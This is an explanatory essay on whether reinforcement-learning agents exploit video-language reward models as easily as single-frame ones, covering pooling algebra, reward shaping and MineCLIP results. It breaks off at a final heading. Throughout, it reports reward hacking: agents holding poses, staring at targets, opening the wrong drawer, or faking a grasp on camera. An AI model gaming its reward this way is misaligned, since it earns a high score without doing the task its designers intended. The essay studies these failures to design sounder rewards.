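# Can agents exploit video-language rewards as easily as single-frame rewards?

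## Scoring an agent against a sentence, by single frame or by clip

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, plays a game or moves a robot, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses its next action using a policy, which in the work below is a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit or another stopping point. For a simulated robot, an episode may last only about a hundred steps.

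The reward is the only part of training that conveys what the designer intends, and training favours whatever behaviour collects the most of it. An agent exploits, or "hacks", a reward when it collects a lot of reward without doing the task. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot, rewarded for picking up dirt, can dump the dirt back on the floor and pick it up again.

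In a simulator, the designer can often compute the true reward, the task's real success measure, by reading off how far a drawer has opened. No such readout exists in a real kitchen or for a task like "build a house" in a game. Several groups have therefore tried describing the task in a sentence, filming the agent, and rewarding it according to how well the footage matches the sentence. A frame scorer is a model that rates how well one image matches a sentence, while a clip scorer rates a sequence of frames.

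### Turning pictures and sentences into vectors

Both kinds of scorer commonly rest on encoders, networks that turn an image, a clip or a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers). The best-known pair is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. The training is contrastive. Take a batch of $n$ images with their $n$ captions, encode everything, and compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Then adjust both networks to shrink, for every image $i$,

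$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. The loss is small only when an image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images. For video, clips take the place of images, and the words of a narrator can take the place of captions.

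This is a fairly weak requirement, because the encoders only have to tell apart captions in the same batch. A reward needs to distinguish cases like "an open drawer" and "a drawer that is nearly open", but a batch may never contain both captions.

After training, the frame score takes one line. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder, $o_t$ for the camera frame at step $t$ and $\ell$ for the sentence,

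$$s_t = \cos\big(f(o_t),\, g(\ell)\big) = \frac{f(o_t)\cdot g(\ell)}{\lVert f(o_t)\rVert\,\lVert g(\ell)\rVert}.$$

A clip score needs one more part, a function $h$ that pools the vectors of the last $k$ frames into a single clip vector:

$$S_t = \cos\big(h(f(o_{t-k+1}),\dots,f(o_t)),\, g(\ell)\big).$$

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MineCLIP, a Minecraft scorer of this form with $k=16$, and tries two choices of $h$. Average pooling takes the mean of the frame vectors, which discards their order. Attention pooling passes them through a small transformer, which can use their order but doesn't have to. Some other clip scorers feed the whole clip into one video network, without computing separate frame vectors.

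### Three ways to pay a clip score

A clip scorer gives one number per clip, while the agent takes many actions, so the designer has to choose when to pay.

Per-step reward slides the window along with the agent and pays the current score at every step. Fan and colleagues first convert the scores into a probability $P_t$ that the clip matches the task's sentence rather than the others on a list of $N$ sentences. They then subtract the level of a blind guess:

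$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right).$$

Score-change reward pays the rise or fall since the previous step:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}.$$

End-of-episode reward pays once. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, thin a 128-step episode to 32 frames, encode them as one clip vector $z^v$, and compare it with the task vector $z^d$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0, & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v, & t = T \end{cases}$$

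where $T$ is the last step. (They use the plain product of the vectors, without dividing by their lengths.)

This choice greatly affects how much an agent can gain from an exploit. Suppose the score climbs steadily from 0 to 0.6 over ten steps, then stays at 0.6 for ninety more while the agent stands still. If the reward at each step is the score itself, the agent collects about 57, of which 54 comes from standing still. Score-change reward gives 0.6 in total, all of it during the climb. End-of-episode reward depends on how the scorer rates the whole video, including the frozen part. Designers can apply the same rules to frame scores, so a comparison between a frame scorer and a clip scorer is fair only if both use the same rule.

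### Static, motion and scene exploits

A false positive is a high score for behaviour that does not do the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave five out of five to an episode that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it. A measuring error like this becomes an exploit when training steers a policy towards it, because the policy then produces the error repeatedly. Exploits of visual rewards fall roughly into three kinds.

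A static exploit earns reward by holding a pose or a view. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case, a simulated humanoid meant to run. Running requires alternating the legs, but a single-frame scorer gives its highest score to one posture, so the agent earns the most reward by returning to that posture repeatedly. Clip scorers can also be exploited this way, as when some of Fan and colleagues' Minecraft agents stared at the target object without walking up to it.

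In a motion exploit, the agent makes a movement that resembles the task without doing it. For example, a robot arm scored against the sentence "robot closing a drawer" might sweep its gripper forward through the air next to the drawer. The clip would show the right kind of movement even though the drawer stays open.

A scene exploit relies on an arrangement of objects, or a camera view, that the scorer misreads. The clearest recent example is in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of the episode and estimates the probability of success. Over training, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure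 of completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The boundary between the kinds of exploit is not sharp here, because pulling the wrong drawer is also a movement that resembles the task, but Robometer's error was in identifying which drawer the sentence meant, not in judging the movement.

### The single-frame record, 2018 to 2023

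The case against single-frame scorers is older than CLIP. Before rewards were based on sentences, robotics groups trained classifiers on pictures of success and failure and used their output as the reward. Later papers cite Fu and colleagues' 2018 work, usually under the name VICE, for the finding that policies exploit such classifiers. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) cite it in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* and explain that the policy reaches states unlike the classifier's training data, where the classifier's output can be badly wrong.

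Fu and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent "can learn to exploit the classifier", but they describe no policy doing so. Their results support only the weaker claim that a fixed classifier made a poor reward. They trained one to separate examples of success from states that a random policy had visited, then left it unchanged while a new policy trained against it. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. It finished about 2.7 metres from the goal on average with the fixed classifier, and 0.6 metres with VICE. The classifier in that task used joint angles and coordinates, not images. The fixed classifier also failed in a pushing task that combined joint readings with images. Only one task, a small maze, used images alone, and the researchers judged that both methods did well there.

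An agent's failure to learn is also weak evidence that it exploited its reward, because an accurate reward can still give a policy too little information to learn from. On the crawling and pushing tasks, VICE beat even an agent that received the true success signal on reaching the goal region, and that second agent was clearly not exploiting its reward.

According to *SERL* (2024), VICE counters exploitation of the classifier by adding every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure and updating the classifier after each round. The reward for a state that fools the classifier therefore tends to fall soon after the policy finds it.

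Singh and colleagues have better, though indirect, evidence. They trained a real robot arm from camera images alone on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and shelving a book. Policies trained on a fixed classifier failed all ten trials on each task. The team then had a person regularly check the image that the classifier had rated highest since the last check, and label it as success or failure. Twenty-five such labels raised success on the pushing task from 0% to 60%, and fifty raised it on the draping task from 0% to 100%. Seventy-five did not improve the bookshelf task, which needed VICE as well. Because the labels went to the highest-rated images, they were well suited to correcting false positives. False positives were therefore probably much of the trouble in the first two tasks, though success rates alone cannot confirm what the failing policies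 were doing.

Two papers from late 2023 that used CLIP-style models to score frames against sentences suggest the opposite. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid with the frame score $s_t$ at every step, using prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight tasks: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. The team saw little sign of reward hacking. Some behaviour in early runs with smaller CLIP models looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared with larger models. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

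All eight of those tasks, however, require the robot to hold a pose. A person counted an episode as a success if the robot was in the right pose for at least half of the steps, so the experiment could hardly have revealed an agent freezing when it should move. An agent could still hold the wrong pose. For "arms crossed", the team selected the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and it succeeded in none of 100 episodes. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's inability to tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. That is probably right, but a high-scoring policy in the wrong pose also fits the definition of a static exploit, so the choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of wording.

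Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, gave their agents tasks that end in a recognisable state, such as finding or lifting an object in a simulated house or opening an app on an emulated Android phone. They turned frame scores into a probability that the current frame matched the goal sentence rather than the other sentences in the task set. If this probability passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. This rule removes the main incentive for a static exploit, because the agent cannot collect more reward by staying in a high-scoring state, but a single misjudged frame still gives the full reward.

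Baumli and colleagues found that the scorer's reward and the true reward rose together, with a systematic gap between them. They report no reward hacking "within the training budget", but they define reward hacking narrowly, as the true reward falling while the scorer's reward keeps rising. The drawer policies of Luo and colleagues would not count as reward hacking under this definition, because their true success rate rose, even though they opened the wrong drawer far more often over the same training.

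So there is less early evidence than either side's citations suggest. One side has a warning and some failed training runs, and the other has two fairly clean results on tasks that left little room for static exploits. The evidence is also old and comes from scorers that were small by present standards. Opinion has since moved against those scorers, and *MARVL* (2026) describes CLIP rewards as "frequently compromised by semantic misalignment and false positives". Single-frame rewards are still in use, however. *Reward-Zero* (2026) builds its reward from CLIP's rating of the current frame, with a penalty for looking like the starting image. The assembly robots in *PAKT* (2026) get a reward of 1 whenever a classifier on their wrist-camera images gives a probability above 0.85.

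Rocamonde and colleagues had already proposed video encoders as the way to go beyond tasks that a single image can define. A humanoid frozen mid-stride can look like it is running in one frame, but sixteen frames of the same pose do not look much like running. Robometer, however, used eight frames and still rewarded the agent for the wrong drawer. It is therefore unclear whether adding time removes exploits or changes their form.

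## What a clip score can and cannot rule out in principle

We can answer part of this question with algebra before training an agent, because some exploits follow from how a scorer pools its frames or how a designer gives the score to the agent as reward.

### Averaging the frames

Scale every frame vector to length 1 and call the results $u_1,\dots,u_k$. Do the same to the sentence vector and call it $v$, so that frame $i$ has the score $s_i = u_i\cdot v$. If the scorer averages the frame vectors and multiplies the average by $v$, the clip score is

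$$\bar u\cdot v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\cdot v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i,$$

which is the mean of the frame scores. A mean never exceeds its largest member, so no clip scores higher than one that repeats the best single frame $k$ times. Holding the best frame is therefore optimal, just as it is against a frame scorer. Averaging does dilute brief errors. With sixteen frames, a view that fools the scorer for one step adds only a sixteenth of its score, whereas one misjudged frame earned the full reward under Baumli and colleagues' threshold rule. But this is no obstacle to an agent that can hold the misleading view.

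Cosine similarity changes the result, because it also rescales the average to length 1:

$$\cos(\bar u, v) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i}{\lVert \bar u\rVert}.$$

If all the frames are identical, $\lVert\bar u\rVert = 1$ and dividing by it leaves the score unchanged. If they differ, the average is shorter than 1, so dividing by its length raises any positive score. In an invented two-dimensional example, the sentence is at $(1, 0)$ and two poses are at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Each pose scores 0.6 when held. Their average is $(0.6, 0)$, which rescales to $(1, 0)$ and scores 1.0, so an agent that alternates between the poses scores higher than one that holds either.

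This effect can reward a humanoid for alternating its legs, as runners do, but the score doesn't depend on the order or timing of the frames. Eight frames of one stance followed by eight of the other score exactly as much as a switch at every step, so a humanoid could earn the higher score by shifting its weight on the spot. The effect is also probably much smaller in practice than in the example, because frames of the same scene tend to have similar vectors. If the two poses' vectors had a cosine of 0.9, rescaling would raise the score by only 2.6%, and alternating would score higher than holding the better pose only if the poses' own scores were within about 5% of each other.

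Learned layers after the pooling step can change both results. MineCLIP has two such layers, which Fan and colleagues initialized so that they barely changed the average, then trained. These layers can map the average to any point, so the best clip need not be a held frame or an alternation. They could even learn to lower the scores of averages typical of frozen clips.

Scorers that average frame vectors cannot recover the order of the frames, because two clips with the same frames in a different order have the same average. A clip of a drawer closing, played backwards, shows a drawer opening, and these scorers give both clips the same score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *RESUME* that reversing a clip leaves the output of this kind of pooling exactly the same. They also ran an order-sensitive probe on the outputs of frozen image encoders, and its answer flipped on 75–86%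 of reversed clips. The frame vectors therefore carry information about order that averaging discards.

### Attention pooling and missing negatives

Attention pooling lets the frame vectors interact. If the network also receives each frame's position, it can give a clip and its reversal different vectors. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training data.

The contrastive loss lowers the scores of only the mismatched video-text pairs in a batch, known as negatives. If a clip of a closing drawer shares its batch with cooking, football and traffic, the network can bring the loss close to zero just by recognising the drawer. The loss contains no term for the same clip frozen or reversed, so the scores of those versions are a by-product of whatever else the network learned. An agent in training can easily produce such footage, even if the network's training videos contain none.

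The obvious remedy is to train on such clips as negatives. *Test of Time* (2023) joined clips into ordered pairs and contrasted each pair with a version in which the video and text had different orders. It reports that the loss terms for these mismatched versions contributed most to the model's sensitivity to time. Some later robot reward models are trained on rewound videos for a similar reason.

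Ordinary training can leave even a strong recent model with little sensitivity to whether a clip runs forward or backward. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which turns both clips and sentences into vectors, on 990 clips and their reversed copies. The vectors for a clip and its reversal had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 and were an average distance of 0.29 apart. The vectors for captions of the two directions, such as "a hand pushes a cup" and "a hand pulls a cup", were 0.67 apart on average. The difference between the clip vectors was also barely aligned with the difference between the caption vectors, with an average cosine of 0.09.

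Those figures give a rough estimate of the signal a reward could use. For any one pair, multiplying the two lengths by the cosine gives the total margin, over both captions, by which the right clip outscores the wrong one. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.017, or a little under 0.01 per caption, but this is only an estimate because the product of averages need not equal the average of the products. A policy could learn from a gap that small only if lighting, camera angle and other irrelevant details moved the score by less.

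Oyama and colleagues then trained the model with reversed and shuffled clips as negatives. The plainest version of this training damaged general retrieval, the ability to find a video from a description of what is visible in it. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 58.4% to 50.1% when they trained all the weights of the language model. Their final method, which kept the outputs close to the original model's and gave extra weight to each clip's own reversal, held general retrieval at 58.4%. It also raised accuracy from 55.5% to 63.2% on a search in which every clip's reversed copy was among the candidates, though more than a third of these searches still failed. The damage from the plainest version matters for rewards because scene exploits may replace motion exploits if a scorer learns direction but becomes worse at recognising objects.

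Reversed and shuffled negatives also don't directly train a network to reject static exploits, in which an agent holds a pose. Reversing or shuffling a frozen clip leaves it unchanged, and neither operation turns footage of movement into footage of stillness. A network could therefore learn both directions of every action without ever training on a held pose as a wrong answer. Training directly against held poses requires clips that repeat a single frame, paired as negatives with sentences that describe movement. A network might learn to reject such clips without training on them, but the designer would have to test for it.

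Unfinished actions raise the same difficulty. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took matching pairs of game footage and instructions and altered one or the other, for example by reversing the footage, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one off. The altered pairs kept high similarity scores, even though the footage no longer showed the instruction being carried out.

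### What holding and oscillating earn

The earlier comparison of reward rules counted every step equally. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used for MineCLIP's agents, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 after discounting.

As an invented example, suppose a score starts at 0.2, an exploit can raise it to at most 0.8, and the agent can move between the two in one step. The table gives the total discounted reward over an endless episode for three behaviours. The last column uses a version of score-change reward that counts rises but ignores falls.

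| Behaviour | Per-step reward | Score-change reward | Rises only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay at 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to 0.8 and hold | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 | 50 | 0.3 | 30 |

Holding a score of 0.8 earns $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$ under per-step reward, but only a single reward of 0.6 under score-change reward. Repeatedly raising and lowering the score by 0.6 earns $0.6 - 0.6\gamma + 0.6\gamma^2 - \dots = 0.6/1.99$, or about 0.3, under score-change reward. Without penalties for falls in the score, it earns $0.6/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 30, which is fifty times what holding earns under score-change reward. Removing the penalties therefore replaces a static exploit with an incentive to move back and forth.

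This has happened with a hand-written reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A reward can leave falls unpunished without this problem. For comparison with MineCLIP, Fan and colleagues hand-wrote a reward for approaching a cow. The agent received it only when it came closer than it had been before in that episode, so it gained nothing by backing off and returning. In the hunting task, they reset the record distance whenever the agent hit the cow, because the cow then runs away and the agent has to chase it.

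Penalizing drops in the score works only if the score drops when the agent undoes its work. *Event2Reward* (2026), which trains a robot reward model to estimate task progress, requires the estimate to drop when the robot loses progress, because otherwise the action that lost it may earn a positive reward. A scorer that averages frame vectors can fail to meet this requirement, since it gives the same score to a window in which a drawer closes and one in which it reopens.

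Better perception of movement can create a new exploit under per-step reward. A clip scorer that judges movement perfectly might give 0.8 to any window in which a drawer closes, 0.2 to any in which it opens, and 0.3 to any in which a closed drawer sits still. A robot that closes the drawer and stops then earns 0.3 per step, while one that keeps opening and closing it averages about 0.5. No static exploit is left, but the policy that earns the most reward never finishes the job. The drawer should close once, but per-step reward rewards every repeat that fits in the episode. Running does not have this problem because the movement is supposed to continue.

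### Potential-based shaping over windows

In the table, score-change reward makes the static exploit look almost worthless. Yet holding 0.8 is still the best of the three behaviours. To see why, write $S_t$ for the clip score at step $t$ and add up the discounted changes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(S_{t+1}-S_t) = -S_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}S_t.$$

The sum on the right is the total per-step reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total score-change reward is one hundredth of that sum, minus the starting score. This matches the table, where $0.01\times 80 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and $0.01\times 50 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Since no policy can change the starting score, the two rules rank all policies in the same order. MineCLIP's score-change formula is undiscounted in this way.

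The size of the exploit relative to any other reward does change. Suppose finishing the task gives a bonus of 1 and ends the episode. Under per-step reward, an agent holding a score of 0.8 would give up 80 in future reward to collect the bonus. Under score-change reward, it would give up nothing, because holding the score earns no further reward.

Without such a bonus, rewarding changes in score can still favour stalling when finishing is risky. Suppose the final move raises the score from 0.8 to 1.0 seven times in ten, and otherwise knocks the object out of reach and drops the score permanently to 0.2. The average change is $0.7\times 0.2 - 0.3\times 0.6 = -0.04$, so the agent does better by not trying. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same hidden objective and makes the same argument about risk. Its remedy is to multiply the later score by the discount factor.

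This remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), the paper that Klassen's slides present. They start from a task with a reward $R$ and allow the designer to choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. The designer then pays $R + F$, where

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The best policies for $R + F$ are the same as the best policies for $R$. They also prove a converse: adding any other kind of reward for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

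A clip score depends on the last $k$ frames, not just on the present state. We can apply the theorem by counting those frames as part of the state, $x_t = (s_t, o_{t-k+1},\dots,o_t)$, and setting $\Phi(x_t) = S_t$. (At the start of an episode, the first frame can fill the empty places.) Each step drops the oldest frame and adds a new one, so the enlarged state still contains everything needed to predict the next state. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) similarly proves its version of the result for robot arms over a state that includes a record of the milestones reached. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, go further and allow the potential to depend on the whole history.

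The proof takes one line. Over an endless episode,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\gamma S_{t+1}-S_t) = (\gamma S_1 - S_0) + (\gamma^2 S_2-\gamma S_1)+\dots = -S_0,$$

because each later score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. All three behaviours in the table would earn $-0.2$. The agent that moves to 0.8 collects 0.592 on the first step, then loses 0.008 on every step it stays there, and those small losses cancel the gain and leave the same $-0.2$. Since this holds for every policy, shaping leaves second-best and third-best policies in their places too, as Klassen points out.

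A clip score used as a potential for reward shaping cannot make an exploit optimal, however bad the scorer is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property and notes that it holds even if the potential changes during training. However, the score alone gives the agent no incentive to do anything. It can only help the agent learn a task defined by another reward faster, and a misleading score can still misdirect the agent's exploration throughout training.

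Shaping preserves the best policy for the reward it is added to, so an agent can still exploit any flaws in that reward. *Event2Reward* adds its shaping term to the environment's own reward. Tan and colleagues wanted real robots to learn without constant supervision, so they count a task as complete when their model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. The best policy for that reward may be one that produces a false positive above 0.95, and shaping would preserve it.

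Their experiments still suggest that the form of the reward matters a good deal. On three real-robot tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time, against 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. They report that agents without the shaping reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. This is one ablation in one system, but the algebra also predicts that agents will stall when the finishing move is risky.

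Finite episodes need one more correction. Over $N$ steps the discounted shaping terms sum to $\gamma^N S_N - S_0$, and the agent can influence $S_N$. After 100 steps, a final score of 0.8 adds about 0.29 and a final score of 0.2 adds about 0.07, so the agent has a reason to finish on a high-scoring window. Forbes and colleagues describe the standard fix, due to Grześ, which sets the potential to zero at the last step. Without this fix, a shaping term used alone is in effect an end-of-episode reward for the last window and can be exploited in the same ways.

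The guarantee seems to apply even to scores computed from camera images, because the scores cancel whatever they depend on, and Forbes and colleagues' derivation allows potentials of arbitrary variables. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which uses an image-based reward model as its potential, states that the guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state. The practical difficulty is in learning. MineCLIP's reward depends on sixteen frames, but the policy network receives only the current one, along with readings such as compass and position, so it cannot predict its reward exactly, even when the reward has the right form.

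### What one camera cannot show

A clip score cannot distinguish two behaviours that produce the same footage, because it is computed from pixels. Better pooling, more negatives and a careful reward rule do not change this, and a longer clip helps only if the extra frames differ.

In the best-known example, the judges were people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, developed with DeepMind's safety team, in which a person repeatedly watched two video clips of an agent and chose the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to those choices and trained the agent on it. In one task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its gripper in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the gripper held nothing.

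The evaluators watched video, and people can tell a clip from its reversal or from a still. But a flat image from one position did not show how far the gripper was from the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post doesn't give a figure for how often the false grasp occurred, but it shows that an agent can find such a grasp under clip-based feedback.

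Extra frames can help when something moves. If the gripper rises and the object stays on the table, the clip shows that the grasp was false, which no single frame would. But the policy controls the movement, and an agent that already earns a high score for an apparent grasp has no reason to lift. The designer can give it a reason by asking for "lifting the cup" instead of "grasping the cup", so that the clip has to include the movement that would reveal a false grasp.

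A second camera is the more direct solution. Tan and colleagues compared single-view and multi-view versions of their model on 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. The recordings were split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The single-view version judged 83.9% of the outcomes correctly, and the multi-view version 92.8%. They attribute the difference to moments when something blocks the view, such as a hand covering the block it is stacking. Even with the extra views, the model misjudged 13 recordings, and no policy had yet been trained against it, which could expose more errors.

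## Minecraft agents trained on MineCLIP and its successor CLIP4MC

Minecraft agents play in first person, so an agent changes its own footage whenever it turns its head. A robot arm in front of a fixed camera can fool a reward model only by moving itself or the objects around it. A Minecraft agent can also find a view that scores well and keep looking at it, which makes the game a demanding test of whether reward models that score video clips prevent static exploits.

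### Training MineCLIP on narrated videos

Fan and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, about 33 years of footage, and took 640,000 captioned clips from them to train MineCLIP. They searched the transcripts for the names of the game's creatures, blocks and items, and extended each match into a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around a random moment in the passage and gave the network sixteen evenly spaced frames from it. The network started from CLIP's published weights. Training adjusted only the last two layers of the image and text encoders, plus the new layers that turn frame vectors into a clip vector. There were two versions, one using average pooling and the other attention pooling.

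Each passage names an object, but a player who mentions a cow may be milking it, hunting it or walking past it, so the captions often provided little training signal about anything beyond the object.

The time scale also differs between training and use. The training frames span 8 to 16 seconds, while an agent's reward depends on frames from its last sixteen steps. Minecraft updates its world twenty times a second, so if each step lasts one update, those frames cover less than a second. Walking towards a distant cow for that long barely changes the picture. Over such a short window, a clip scorer may behave much like a frame scorer.

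### The DIRECT and DELTA rewards

Fan and colleagues' per-step reward, DIRECT, is $\max(P_t - 1/N,\, 0)$, and their score-change reward, DELTA, is $P_t - P_{t-1}$. Here $P_t$ is the probability that the clip matches the task's sentence rather than one of the other $N - 1$ sentences on the list. For "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep".

Subtracting $1/N$ mattered a great deal. When the team used the raw $P_t$ as the reward at every step instead, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 0%, and success at milking one fell from 64.5% to 8.6%. The team says it subtracts $1/N$ and cuts the reward off at zero to avoid rewarding very uncertain estimates. The raw probability gives a reward of roughly $1/N$ per step even when the scorer cannot identify what the clip shows. An agent therefore keeps collecting reward without making progress on the task, and loses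 that reward if success ends the episode.

The twelve tasks came in three groups, and the team trained one policy for each group. In the animal tasks, the agent started with the right tool and with a cow, a sheep and a pig nearby, and it had to act on the correct animal. In the combat tasks, it had armour and a sword and faced a monster. Both groups used DIRECT and added a bonus for true success, read from the simulator. The four "creative" tasks were to find a portal (a doorway to another region of the game), find an ocean, dig a hole and lay carpet. These tasks had no success check in code, so the only reward was MineCLIP's score, calculated using DELTA.

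The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The number after ± is the spread between runs. The table leaves out two combat tasks in which neither MineCLIP version exceeded 2% success.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, average | Hand-written reward | True success only | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
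| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Find a portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
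| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

### What the pooling comparison isolates

The comparison between the two MineCLIP versions is fairly clean, because they share training clips and a policy training method and differ only in how they pool the frames. Attention pooling did better on all four animal tasks, and on hunting a cow the gap is far larger than the spread between runs. This is consistent with the algebra of average pooling, under which the best policy tends to be holding the best view. However, the average-pooled score may instead have been too uninformative to learn from, and success rates can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't record what the failing agents did. The team also seems to have chosen DIRECT for the animal tasks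 based on the attention version's results, so average pooling might have done better with another formula.

The attention version's advantage did not carry over to the other groups. Average pooling was clearly better at fighting a zombie, 72.3% to 47.3%. A zombie walks towards the player, so an agent that only keeps it in view is already well placed to fight it, and frame order may add little. Average pooling also did better at finding a portal, 89.8% to 37.4%, but the attention version's spread of 40.8 points shows that its runs varied widely. Two runs near 9% and one near 95% would produce those numbers. The ocean results vary too much to show which version is better.

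The comparison with ordinary CLIP is much weaker evidence about the effect of using several frames, because MineCLIP also differs from CLIP in its training data, which alone could explain the gap. CLIP had never trained on Minecraft, whose blocky animals look little like real ones, and Fan and colleagues suspect that its scores were misleading. On the spider-fighting task, agents rewarded only for true success had a success rate of 47.8%, while agents trained on CLIP's scores had a rate of 0%, so the CLIP scores apparently did harm.

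The bonus for true success makes exploits harder to see in the animal and combat results. An agent that exploits the scorer misses the bonus, so these tasks mostly test whether MineCLIP's score can guide an agent to a success it would rarely reach by chance. The attention-pooling version of MineCLIP evidently could do this for hunting a cow.

The creative results have a different problem, because the attention version of MineCLIP was also used to judge success. To check its judgments, the team had people label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. The team then averaged MineCLIP's scores over each episode, split the averages into two clusters, and counted an episode as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the cluster centres. Agreement with the human labels was nearly perfect, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed successes and false alarms, with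 a maximum of 100) between 97.4 and 100. Scores were lower on five more complex tasks tested on YouTube footage, falling to 63.7 for "build a house".

A policy trained on a scorer tends to move towards behavior that the scorer misjudges, so high agreement on a fixed set of recordings is only limited reassurance. An agent that gazed at a portal from a distance would get a high average score and could count as a success. The test was slightly fairer for the average-pooling agents because a different model evaluated them than the one that had rewarded them, although the two models were trained on the same clips and probably shared many errors.

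Self-imitation could also have strengthened exploits. During training, the agents stored their best episodes and learned to copy them. An episode was stored if it succeeded or if its total reward was well above the average of those already stored. In the animal and combat task groups, the agent copied true successes more often than episodes that only scored well. The creative tasks had no independent check for success, and their threshold for a high score was half a standard deviation above the average instead of two. The agent could therefore learn to copy an episode that scored well without succeeding.

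Self-imitation also helped a great deal when the stored episodes were good. The team trained a single agent for all twelve tasks by copying successful episodes from the earlier runs. Success rose from 12.1% to 73.5% at shearing a sheep and from 37.4% to 99.1% at finding a portal, with spreads below one point, but fell from 83.5% to 46.8% at hunting a cow. Since changing the training method can shift success this much with the same scorer, gaps between scorers may partly reflect how the policies were trained.

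### Agents that stared without approaching

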